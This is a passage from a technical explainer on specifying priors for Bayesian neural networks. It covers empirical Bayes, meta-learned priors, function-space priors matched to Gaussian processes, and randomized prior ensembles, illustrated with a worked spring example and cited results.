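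On a breast cancer dataset with 114 test cases, the models with each of the three sparse priors classified 110 correctly and the model with the Gaussian prior classified 107, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The Gaussian model had the lowest calibration error, at 0.027 compared with 0.029 to 0.032 for the others. Arnstad and colleagues leave open how the priors behave in large networks, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may be too slow.

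### Fitting the scale to the training data

Someone with no belief about sparsity or scale can choose the prior that makes the training data most probable. This method, called **empirical Bayes**, maximises the evidence, or marginal likelihood. For the spring, this can be done exactly. The log evidence is highest at $l = 1.07$, where it is −2.55, compared with −2.56 at $l = 1$, so the original choice was close to the best by this criterion.

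For a network, the evidence needs an approximation. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, revived the one MacKay had used in 1992. If $\hat w$ is the peak of the posterior and $H$ is the curvature of the negative log posterior there, then

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) + \log p(\hat w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det\frac{H}{2\pi} .$$

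The last term penalises sharp peaks. For the spring, $H = 21$ and the three terms are −0.62, −1.34 and −0.60, which add up to −2.56. The formula is exact in this case because the posterior is Gaussian.

For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Immer and colleagues replaced it with $\tau J^T J + l^2 I$, the matrix from the discussion of prior conformity, or its counterpart for classification. The determinant of either matrix can be computed from a matrix with one row for each pair of data point and output. When that matrix was also too large, they treated each layer separately and approximated its block of $H$ by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these two matrices have a million entries each.

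1. Train the weights for a while with the current prior.
2. Every few epochs, compute the approximate log evidence at the current weights.
3. Take several gradient steps on the prior variance of each layer and on the noise level, holding the weights fixed, and return to step 1.
4. After training, compare different architectures by their evidence and keep the highest.

The method needs no validation data. Immer and colleagues report that it outperformed cross-validation and manual tuning on standard regression and image classification datasets, particularly in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Among the roughly 40 architectures they compared per dataset, those with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy.

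The approximation assumes that the weights are at a peak, which is false during training. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also reports the criticism that it considers only one peak. In a tanh network with 50 hidden units, each peak has about $3 \times 10^{79}$ copies, so if the copies do not overlap, the formula underestimates the log evidence by 183. This error is the same for every prior variance, so it doesn't affect the choice of variance. But it is 433 for 100 units, so a comparison between the two widths could be off by 250.

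A deeper problem is that the evidence does not measure the quality of predictions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) shows that the two can even be negatively correlated, and that choosing settings by the evidence can lead to underfitting as well as overfitting. The spring example shows how the evidence and the quality of predictions can diverge.

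| Prior length-scale $l$ | Posterior mean and standard deviation | Log evidence | Log probability of the second measurement given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.960 ± 0.22 | −9.00 | −1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.960 ± 0.22 | −4.40 | −1.17 |
| 1 | 0.914 ± 0.22 | −2.56 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0.160 ± 0.09 | −8.37 | −5.35 |

The priors with $l = 0.001$ and $l = 0.1$ lead to almost the same posterior, yet their log evidence differs by 4.6. The evidence is even higher for $l = 10$, which gives a stretch of 0.16 and terrible predictions, than for $l = 0.001$, which gives a sensible stretch. This is because the evidence measures how well the prior alone predicts the data, and a very wide prior does this badly even if two measurements are enough to correct it.

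The last column leaves out the first measurement's contribution, so it is an example of the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores part of the data after conditioning on the rest. Lotfi and Izmailov propose this as a partial remedy. They found that it follows performance on new data more closely than the full marginal likelihood does, including when there are many settings to learn.

A prior fitted to the data can overfit. If we fit both the mean and the variance of the spring's prior, the evidence is highest when the mean is 0.96 and the variance is zero. The log evidence rises from −2.55 to −0.60, and the posterior has no epistemic uncertainty after two measurements. Fitting the variance alone can also remove all epistemic uncertainty. If the data had put the stretch at 0.20, below the standard error of 0.22, the best variance would be zero and the posterior would put all its probability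 on the spring not stretching.

Using one variance for a layer of 10,000 weights carries little of this risk, because no single weight has much influence on it, while using a separate variance for each weight carries a lot. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* similarly concludes that the evidence is a reasonable guide for optimising a single prior variance for all the weights or one for each layer, and a poor guide otherwise.

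*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) splits the unknowns into blocks and multiplies the KL term of each block by its own confidence $\gamma$. Setting every $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary posterior. As the $\gamma$ of the prior's scales goes to zero, their distribution collapses to the best-fitting values, which is empirical Bayes. The paper then uses a prior like the horseshoe and gives only the individual scales a tiny $\gamma$. This prunes unneeded units automatically, through the same effect that gave a weight smaller than its standard error a variance of zero in the spring example. An ordinary horseshoe would keep some probability on small non-zero values. However, the pruned model no longer represents any uncertainty about whether the units it removed were unnecessary.

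### Learning the prior from other datasets

Bayes' rule already has a place for earlier data, since the posterior from one dataset can be the prior for the next:

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\, p(w \mid D_1) .$$

According to Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues in 2022 used an approximate posterior from a large pre-training task as the prior for fine-tuning on other tasks. A prior centred on a trained network also avoids the symmetry problem, because after pre-training each hidden unit has a definite function and the sign of each weight is meaningful.

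The formula assumes that both datasets share exactly the same weights. Suppose a factory measured another spring 1,000 times at a load of 1 and found an average stretch of 0.70. If we use that posterior as the prior for our spring, the prior has precision 4,001 and our two measurements add only 20. Our data therefore barely affect the new posterior mean, which is 0.70, even though our spring may differ from the other one.

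Data on several springs would show how much they differ. If the factory's springs have an average stretch of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 between springs, the right prior for a new spring is $N(0.7, 0.04)$. With our two measurements, this prior gives a posterior of 0.82 ± 0.15. Learning a prior from many related datasets is called **meta-learning**.

Rochussen and Fortuin apply the idea to all the weights of a network. Each unit has a Gaussian prior over its incoming weights, and training adjusts the prior's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They make this feasible by quickly computing an approximate posterior for each dataset, one layer at a time.

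1. A small auxiliary network, the inference network, reads each data point $(x_n, y_n)$ and outputs an artificial target for every unit in the first layer, with a noise level for each target.
2. Given these targets, finding the weights into a unit is a linear regression with known noise, so their posterior is an exact Gaussian:

$$S^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \Phi^T \Lambda \Phi, \qquad m = S\,\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \Phi^T \Lambda\, t\big) .$$

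3. Draw the layer's weights from $N(m, S)$, run the data through the layer, and repeat the procedure for the next one. The last layer uses the real targets.

Here $\Phi$ contains the layer's inputs, $t$ the artificial targets and $\Lambda$ their precisions. In the spring example, the formula for $S^{-1}$ gives the familiar posterior precision of 21. Each layer's posterior depends on the weights drawn for earlier layers, so the approximation captures correlations between layers that independent Gaussians cannot represent.

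Training splits each of $M$ datasets into a context set $D_c$ with known answers and a target set with inputs $X_t$ and answers $Y_t$ to predict. It adjusts the priors and the inference networks together to maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log q\big(Y_t^{(j)} \mid D_c^{(j)}, X_t^{(j)}\big) + \mathrm{ELBO}\big(D_c^{(j)}\big)\Big],$$

where ELBO is the evidence lower bound. The first term rewards good predictions and the second rewards a prior under which the datasets are probable and an accurate posterior. Using the evidence lower bound alone, Rochussen and Fortuin found that training on sawtooth and step functions could not get away from the standard prior it had started with. With the predictive term alone, the learned priors were poor or training became unstable.

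The method learned priors from datasets of sawtooth functions, step functions and artificial heart signals, and functions drawn from these priors were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. A version trained on MNIST images with missing pixels produced many recognisable digits. All of these priors are Gaussian over the weights, so a Gaussian prior can describe functions with jumps. The usual complaints about Gaussian weight priors are therefore largely about their zero means, independence and equal variances.

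They used a learned prior that fits the problem to test whether the quality of the posterior approximation still matters. They compared six inference methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (or a stochastic-gradient version of it) and independent-Gaussian variational inference, on three artificial problems and on rainfall over central Europe. For the rainfall test, they withheld every measurement from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior nearly always gave better predictions than a standard Gaussian prior, but the methods still differed considerably, so a good prior did not make up for poor inference.

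These results are consistent with the work of Cheng and colleagues, who found little difference between simple priors but noted that learned or structured priors could behave differently.

A learned prior can overfit when there are few datasets to learn from. On Abalone, Rochussen and Fortuin trained on two datasets, the male and female animals, and tested on the infants. The fully learned prior overfitted. The best version learned the prior for 80% of the weights, starting from the early layers, and kept the standard Gaussian for the rest. On gene-expression data from groups of cells, with ten training datasets, learning half of the prior worked best. Each experiment had only one test dataset, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other problems. The computation also grows steeply with layer width, because each unit's posterior requires inverting a matrix with one row per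 incoming weight. The method needs several related datasets, and Rochussen and Fortuin describe the case of a single dataset as unsolved.

### What each route asks of the user

| Route | What the user must know or have | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The type of layer, and evidence from similar networks | Heavy tails helped fully connected networks but not convolutional ones |
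| Sparse scale mixtures | A rough number of relevant inputs, and which weights belong together | Large networks, where accurate sampling is too slow |
| Marginal likelihood | Only the training data and a family of priors | Many fitted settings, or a poor approximation to the evidence |
| Pre-trained network | A trained network with the same architecture, and a judgement of how similar the tasks are | A confident prior from a task that differs from the new one |
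| Meta-learning | Several datasets from the same source | Very few datasets, or wide layers |

A hospital with data on 300 patients and a doctor's guess about which kinds of measurement matter could use a sparse prior, with exact sampling on a small network. If twenty hospitals had collected similar data, meta-learning would be more attractive because nobody would have to guess. A team fine-tuning an image classifier usually already has a pre-trained network, so it mainly has to decide how wide to make the prior around it. Of these options, only the sparse prior directly uses an expert's opinion, and that opinion is about how many inputs matter. An expert who knows how smooth the function is, or how large its values get, needs a way to state a prior over functions, for example as a Gaussian process.

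## Specifying the prior over functions instead

A Gaussian process can express an expert's beliefs about how smooth or how large a function is, but it is harder to build those beliefs into a neural network. Suppose the experimenter with the spring no longer trusts the straight-line model and believes only that the stretch at any load has a prior standard deviation of 1 and varies smoothly, with a length-scale of 1. Under the covariance function that Neal obtained from sines and cosines, the stretches at loads of 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.61. But the network $f(x, w) = wx$ always predicts exactly twice as much stretch at a load of 2 as at a load of 1, so a prior on $w$ can at best approximate the experimenter's belief.

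### Tuning the weight prior to match a Gaussian process

In 2017 Daniel Flam-Shepherd and colleagues proposed choosing the weight prior that minimises the KL divergence from the induced function prior to a chosen Gaussian process. This requires the density of the network's function values, which has no formula, so they approximated it by matching moments. For the spring, the exact divergence is infinite whatever the variance of $w$, so it can't be used to choose that variance. The network's pairs of stretches all lie on one line in the plane, and the Gaussian process gives that line probability zero.

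*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the samples of one distribution to turn them into samples of the other. This distance stays finite when the distributions do not overlap. For the spring at loads of 1 and 2, its root-mean-square version reaches a minimum of 0.72 when $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.55. The minimum is above zero because straight lines cannot match curves.

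Tran and colleagues used the average distance, which equals

$$W_1 = \max_{\phi}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{process}}\big[\phi(f)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}\big[\phi(f)\big]\Big) .$$

Here $f$ is the list of function values at chosen inputs, called measurement points, and $\phi$ is any function whose output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose that at a single input the standard deviation is 3 for the network's outputs and 1 for the process. The best $\phi$ is then $-|f|$, and the distance between the two distributions is 1.6. With many inputs the best $\phi$ is unknown, so a small auxiliary network learns it. The matching loop follows.

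1. Pick measurement points, some from the training inputs and some at random from the input domain.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process at these points, and draw as many from the network by sampling weights from its current prior.
3. Adjust $\phi$ for several steps to increase the difference between the two averages, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1.
4. Draw new functions and take one gradient step on the settings of the weight prior to reduce the difference.
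5. Repeat until the distance stops falling, then sample the posterior under the tuned prior in the usual way.

The loop does not use the targets. Tran and colleagues did not fit the Gaussian process to the data either, but drew its height and length-scale at random from a broad distribution.

They tuned three families of weight prior. The simplest is a Gaussian with one variance for each layer's weights and another for its biases, and the second makes those variances random. The third passes Gaussian weights through a normalizing flow, a series of learned transformations, so it can represent correlated, non-Gaussian weights. It matched the process most closely, but the number of parameters to tune grows with the number of weights, so they used it only for fully connected networks.

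On 64 points from a wavy function with a gap in the middle, networks with standard priors were overconfident in the gap, while networks with tuned priors kept the length-scale and height of the chosen process there. Tran and colleagues report large and consistent improvements over other weight priors and popular approximate methods across regression and classification problems. Their tests included two convolutional networks, and their sampler's chains agreed with each other. They concede that there is no theoretical reason why a Gaussian process should be the right prior for these problems. The close matches to the chosen process were for networks with smooth activation functions.

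### Building the process into the network

The covariance function of a very wide network depends on its activation function $\sigma$ as well as its weight prior, so one can also change the prior over functions by changing $\sigma$, as Neal did with sines and cosines. In 2020, Meronen and colleagues derived an activation function for the Matérn family of covariance functions, which differ in how smooth the functions drawn from the prior are. Such derivations exist for only a few covariance functions.

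Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, learned the activation function together with the variances of the weights. They used a network with one wide hidden layer, so its function values are nearly Gaussian. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has a closed-form formula, so they estimated the two covariance matrices from 512 samples each instead of running the inner loop that learns $\phi$. The network did not match a Matérn process well when they learned only the activation function, but learning the variances too improved the match considerably.

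They found that this shallow network matched or beat the deep networks of Tran and colleagues in both its prior and its posterior. On a two-dimensional classification problem, it also came closer to the Gaussian process posterior than a network with Meronen's exact activation function did. Meronen's group had used Monte Carlo dropout for the posterior, and Sendera and colleagues got much better results from Meronen's network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. So a prior that matches a Gaussian process exactly does not help much if dropout approximates the posterior.

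The **ridgelet prior**, which Matsubara, Oates and Briol proposed in 2021, keeps the activation function and computes a distribution for each layer's weights from the covariance function. The resulting network is guaranteed to approach the chosen process. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, point out two drawbacks. Evaluating the prior density requires inverting matrices, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the layer width. The error bound also contains a term of order $D^{-1/d}$ for $D$ numerical integration points and $d$ inputs. Halving that term takes twice as many points with one input and about a thousand times as many with ten.

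**Mercer priors** are their alternative. The log density of a Gaussian vector $f$ with covariance matrix $\mathbf{K}$ is $-\frac{1}{2}f^T\mathbf{K}^{-1}f$ plus a constant. Alberts and Bilionis use the same expression for functions and apply it to whatever function the network computes:

$$\log \pi(w) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n} \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(\int f(x, w)\,\phi_n(x)\,dx\right)^2 + \text{const} .$$

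The functions $\phi_n$ are the eigenfunctions of the covariance function. They are fixed shapes whose weighted sums give the draws from the process, and $\lambda_n$ is the variance of the process along $\phi_n$. For Brownian functions the sum equals $\int f'(x)^2\,dx$. The spring has $f' = w$, so for loads between 0 and 1 the log prior is $-w^2/2$, which matches the standard Gaussian prior the experimenter started with.

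A sampler needs only an unbiased estimate of this sum, so each step uses a few random eigenfunctions and inputs. It has to estimate the two factors of the square from separate batches, because squaring one noisy estimate overestimates the square on average. The work per step grows only linearly with the number of weights, but the sampler may need thousands of steps for each independent draw.

Alberts and Bilionis tested the prior on Brownian motion with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 eigenfunctions. The distribution of outputs was statistically indistinguishable from that of true Brownian motion at most inputs, but wrong near zero. They give the largest error in the covariance as about 0.43 and as less than 5%. The true value at that point is 1, so one of these figures must be a mistake. In a second test, on Brownian paths forced to return to zero, the largest error was 0.024, compared with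 a peak covariance of 0.25. With only 20 eigenfunctions, which account for 99% of the variance, the network followed the general trend but missed the fine jagged detail.

This prior doesn't constrain redundant weights. For the model $f(x) = w_1w_2x$, the density is $\exp(-w_1^2w_2^2/2)$. Integrating over $w_2$ leaves $\sqrt{2\pi}/|w_1|$, which has infinite total mass and is the log-uniform prior that Hron and colleagues criticised. The slope $w_1w_2$ still has a sensible distribution, so predictions may suffer little, but a sampler could drift indefinitely along weights that give the same slope. Multiplying the density by a wide Gaussian over the weights would fix this.

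The method also needs the eigenfunctions. For the smooth covariance function of the spring example, Alberts and Bilionis found that the calculations became unstable after about 100 terms.

### Variational inference on function values

Another option is to leave the weight prior out of the objective. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, let a network with random weights define $q$, a distribution over functions, and compared it directly with a prior over functions. They proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) that it takes on any finite set of inputs. For a measurement set $X$, with $f^X$ for the function values there, their functional evidence lower bound is

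$$\mathcal{L}_X(q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid f(x_n))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^X)\,\|\,p(f^X)\big) .$$

If $X$ contains all the training inputs, the likelihood depends only on $f^X$, and the identity from ordinary variational inference applies with $f^X$ in place of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_X(q) = \log p(D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^X)\,\|\,p(f^X \mid D)\big) \leq \log p(D) .$$

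Otherwise the objective may exceed the log evidence. In the original spring model, for example, every function is zero at a load of 0. If we measure only there, the KL term is zero and the objective can reach −0.60, although the log evidence is −2.56.

Sun and colleagues first chose the measurement points adversarially, to make the KL term as large as possible. This generalised badly, probably because these points lie close to the training data, so nothing encouraged the network to follow the prior elsewhere. They then used a batch of training inputs together with random points from a box around the data. The density of the network's values also has no formula here, but the gradient of the KL term depends only on the slope of the log density, which they estimated from samples.

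In practice they also gave the KL term a larger weight than the bound prescribes, because a few measurement points underestimate the full divergence. With 1,000 training points and batches of 20, each observation gets a fiftieth of its usual weight relative to the KL term, whereas a cold posterior gives the data more weight than usual.

The method can use prior knowledge that isn't built into the architecture. Sun and colleagues took 20 noisy points from $2\sin(4x)$, with a gap in the middle, and used a prior with a periodic component. A ReLU network with five hidden layers continued the wave beyond the data almost exactly as the Gaussian process did, with slightly narrower error bars. The same kind of network with independent Gaussian weights and a standard weight prior could not fit the points. When they multiplied its KL term by 0.001, it fitted the points but did not continue the wave.

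The regression results were good, with some caveats. With one hidden layer of 50 units, the log-likelihood was −2.30 on Boston Housing and −1.03 on Yacht, compared with −2.60 and −2.41 for Bayes by Backprop. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks of the same size had −2.46 and −1.55, possibly on different splits of the data. On Concrete Strength, dropout was slightly better. The prior was a Gaussian process fitted to the same training data by marginal likelihood, so this was empirical Bayes and used no expert knowledge. The main comparison also left out the Gaussian process itself, although the datasets were small enough to use it directly.

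Sun and colleagues included dropout and a Gaussian process in a test on contextual bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward for that action. The table gives the average regret over six tasks, as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

| Method | Hidden layers × units | Mean rank | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional inference | 1 × 50 | 4.7 | 41.9 |
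| Functional inference | 1 × 500 | 3.8 | 41.3 |
| Functional inference | 3 × 500 | 4.2 | 40.9 |
| Gaussian process (its prior) | – | 4.3 | 41.7 |
| Dropout | default | 5.5 | 41.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 × 50 | 10.8 | 52.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 × 500 | 13.7 | 66.2 |

Sun and colleagues' lead over dropout is less than one point, though they describe it as wide, and on most tasks the results of single trials varied by more than that. The better argument for functional inference is that it did not get much worse with ten times as many units, as Bayes by Backprop did. Functional inference stayed stable because its prior over functions stays the same when the network grows.

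### An infinite divergence

Sun and colleagues had warned that the full KL divergence might be infinite. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) made this a general objection. The outputs of a network with $d$ weights, evaluated at more than $d$ inputs, lie on a surface of at most $d$ dimensions. A Gaussian process whose covariance matrix at those inputs is invertible gives that surface probability zero. The divergence on those inputs is therefore infinite for any distribution over the weights, and so is the supremum over all sets of inputs.

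Dropout's point masses had the same problem under a Gaussian prior, and it appears in the spring example with two measurement points. Let $q$ be the old posterior, with a mean slope of 0.914 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and let the prior be the experimenter's new Gaussian process. The KL divergence is 1.46 at a load of 1 alone, but infinite at loads of 1 and 2 together. Adding independent noise to both distributions, as Sun and colleagues did for numerical stability, makes it finite. However, it keeps growing as the noise shrinks, from 3.6 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 to 5.9 with 0.01 and 8.2 with 0.001. An objective with few measurement points and some noise can still train a useful network, but it does not approximate any finite divergence between functions.

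One reply is to give up the free choice of prior. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner et al., 2023) defines both the prior and $q$ through random weights in the same network. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between functions is at most the divergence between weights. For the spring with its original prior, the divergence between functions is 1.46 on any set of non-zero loads. The paper approximates the network by a linear function of its weights to make the calculation feasible. The prior over functions is still the one the architecture induces, so this method does not help someone who wants a particular Gaussian process.

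*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process and changes the divergence. The regularised divergence in effect adds a fixed amount of noise to both distributions, as in the calculation above. This allows any suitable Gaussian process, but the amount of noise becomes another setting that affects the result. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses a Wasserstein distance instead, which needs no added noise. Between the spring's $q$ and the new process, this distance is 2.3 at loads of 1 and 2. However, maximising the objective no longer minimises the KL divergence to the true posterior.

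FSP-Laplace, introduced by Cinquin and colleagues in 2024, trains the network with a penalty from the Gaussian process, roughly $\frac{1}{2}f^T\mathbf{K}^{-1}f$ at the measurement points. It then fits a Gaussian to the weights at the optimum, as MacKay did. This method doesn't need a divergence between distributions over functions. For the spring with loads of 1 and 2 as measurement points, the penalty is $4.07\,w^2/2$, compared with $w^2/2$ under the old prior. The posterior for the slope is then 0.80 ± 0.20 instead of 0.91 ± 0.22.

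*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a prior over functions on noisy samples of $\sin(2\pi x)$, using a tanh network with 50 units per layer and either a Matérn or a periodic prior. It compares the resulting error bars only by eye. The scores it reports are for the ordinary Laplace approximation with a standard Gaussian weight prior, where the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) ranged from 0.45 to 4.36 depending on how the curvature was approximated and the prior width tuned. The demonstration shows that a belief that the function is periodic can affect the error bars, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

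The compatibility condition still matters for new methods. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) builds its approximating family from the prior so that the divergence stays finite. It also notes that samplers designed for a fixed number of dimensions often get worse as the function's evaluation grid gets finer, unless their proposals preserve the Gaussian prior.

### Random functions inside an ensemble

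An ensemble can represent a prior without any divergence or density. Osband and colleagues proposed this in the paper that criticised dropout for ignoring duplicated data. They add a different random function to each member and leave that function untrained. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the resulting members are exact samples from the posterior.

To prove this, let $f(x, w) = x \cdot w$ with prior $N(0, I/l^2)$, and let $X$ now be the matrix of training inputs. For each member, draw $\tilde w$ from the prior and draw a noisy copy of every target, $\tilde y_n \sim N(y_n, 1/\tau)$. Then find the $w$ that minimises

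$$\tau\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\tilde y_n - x_n \cdot w\big)^2 + l^2\,\lVert w - \tilde w\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w = A^{-1}\big(\tau X^T\tilde y + l^2\,\tilde w\big), \qquad A = \tau X^TX + l^2 I .$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian draws, so $w$ is Gaussian, and only its mean and covariance remain to check. The mean is $A^{-1}\tau X^Ty$, the posterior mean. The two sources of randomness are independent, so the covariance is

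$$A^{-1}\Big(\tau^2X^T\tfrac{1}{\tau}X + l^4\,\tfrac{1}{l^2}I\Big)A^{-1} = A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1},$$

which is the posterior covariance. Writing $w = \tilde w + v$ turns the problem into fitting $v$, with ordinary weight decay, to what remains of the noisy targets after subtracting the fixed function $x \cdot \tilde w$. That is the form that Osband and colleagues use for networks.

In the spring example, the ensemble needs both kinds of randomness. With $A = 21$, its members have the correct standard deviation of 0.22, but without the noise on the targets it would be 0.05. If the experimenter also records a room temperature that never varies, each member's fitted temperature weight is its $\tilde w_2$, so the weight varies across members as much as it does under the prior, unlike in an ordinary ensemble.

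For a neural network the result is no longer exact. Each ensemble member gets its own noisy or resampled data and its own frozen random network, and training adjusts a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members' predictions agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because their frozen networks differ.

Osband and colleagues tested this on exploration. In one environment, an agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, and only an agent that goes right every time reaches the reward of 1. An agent that moves at random reaches it about once in $2^N$ episodes, or once in $10^{18}$ for $N = 60$. For an ensemble of 20 small networks with random functions, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without random functions and ensembles whose weights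 were pulled towards random values did not scale to the larger grids, and dropout did poorly.

Before any member has seen a reward, an ordinary ensemble can learn to predict zero everywhere and stop exploring. With random functions, some member is likely to overestimate the value of an unvisited state, which leads the agent to visit it. In a harder version of the cart-pole balancing task, where the pole starts out hanging down and the agent is penalized for moving, only the ensemble with random functions earned any positive reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the results depended strongly on the scale of the random functions, which the user has to choose.

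Adding a function and pulling the weights towards random values are equivalent in the linear case, so the linear proof does not explain why adding a function worked so much better. Osband and colleagues suggest that weight decay only weakly controls the outputs of a large network. The frozen networks were random and contained no knowledge of the task, so these experiments show the value of having some prior disagreement, but not of having the right prior.

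### Where people know something about the function

Engineers often have a simulator that captures a system's main behavior but gets some details wrong. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, turn such a simulator into a prior over functions. For a pendulum, they draw its mass, length and motor strength from plausible ranges and solve the textbook equation of motion, which ignores friction and air resistance. They then add a draw from a Gaussian process to account for what the equation leaves out. Each repetition gives one sample function. Their inference method needs only the gradient of the prior's log density, which they estimate from these samples.

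The simulator prior roughly halved the number of real driving episodes a radio-controlled car needed to learn to reverse into a parking space at speed. In tests on four simulated systems, leaving out the Gaussian process made no difference for three of them, but it worsened the results for the pendulum once there were plenty of data. One would expect the pendulum result if the simulator is wrong in a way that no choice of mass or length can fix.

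Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, combined a function prior with the frozen networks of Osband and colleagues. They trained the frozen part to imitate draws from a Gaussian process, reshaped to be bounded and skewed like real measurements of how strongly a drug binds. They then used the network to help choose 25 molecules to test in each of 50 rounds, from 46,000 candidates.

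With the pretrained prior, the ten best molecules found had an average strength of 0.913, where 1 is the strongest in the collection. The same method reached 0.904 with a hand-designed random prior and 0.897 with a linear prior, while choosing a network's top predictions reached 0.869. However, about 33,000 of the candidates were artificial molecules whose labels came from a Gaussian process similar to the one used for pretraining, so the benchmark favoured the pretrained prior. The simpler priors also achieved most of the gain over choosing the top predictions.

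Ships usually change course smoothly, and *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Koo and Kim, 2026) builds this knowledge into the prior for a network that predicts how a ship's position and speed change from moment to moment. Lee, Koo and Kim kept the Gaussian weight prior and multiplied it by the Gaussian process density of the network's outputs at 20 to 50 measurement points. The product is an ordinary weight prior, so the infinite divergence never arises, and the Gaussian weight prior limits the redundant weights that cause problems for the Mercer prior.

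Over 40 test journeys in New York harbour, the average error of ten-minute forecasts fell from 3.03 km with the weight prior alone to 2.66 km. The errors of individual journeys had a standard deviation of about 1.7 km, so the 0.37 km difference is not conclusive. The negative log-likelihood was slightly worse (18.96 against 18.90). The average error also depended on where the measurement points were. It was 2.66 km with points near turns and slowdowns and 2.80 km with points spread over typical states.

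### Covariance functions, measurement points and cost

The inputs in these applications have a physical meaning, so the distances between them do too. Choosing a covariance function is much harder for photographs or text. Distances between pixel values are a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing, and sentences have no obvious distance at all. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) uses Bayesian convolutional networks as the function prior for images, which brings back the question of what their weight priors mean. One can also measure distances between the internal representations of a pre-trained network. Wang-Henderson and colleagues did this for molecules, describing each with 768 numbers. One of their priors had a length-scale of about 14, a value that chemical knowledge doesn't help to choose.

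The measurement points are effectively part of the prior. In the spring example with the penalty from FSP-Laplace, adding a load of 3 to the loads of 1 and 2 changes the fitted slope from 0.80 to 0.65, because a stretch of 2.4 at that load is improbable under a process with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter already believed this, but the penalty did not apply at that load until it was added. With many inputs, no practical number of points covers the domain. Sun and colleagues drew each coordinate from an interval twice as wide as the range of the data. With the 13 inputs of Boston Housing, only one random point in 8,192 falls inside the data's range in every coordinate, so a point would rarely land in a gap between two clusters of houses. Images drawn uniformly look like television static, and a prior enforced on them may have little effect on photographs.

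Computation also limits the number of measurement points. The time needed to draw exact samples from a Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number, and the matching loop of Tran and colleagues repeats these draws at every step. They argue that the computation is worthwhile because it is done once, before inference, and does not grow with the dataset. The posterior must still be sampled afterwards, and Sendera and colleagues point out that the flexible priors that match a process best also make the posterior harder to approximate.
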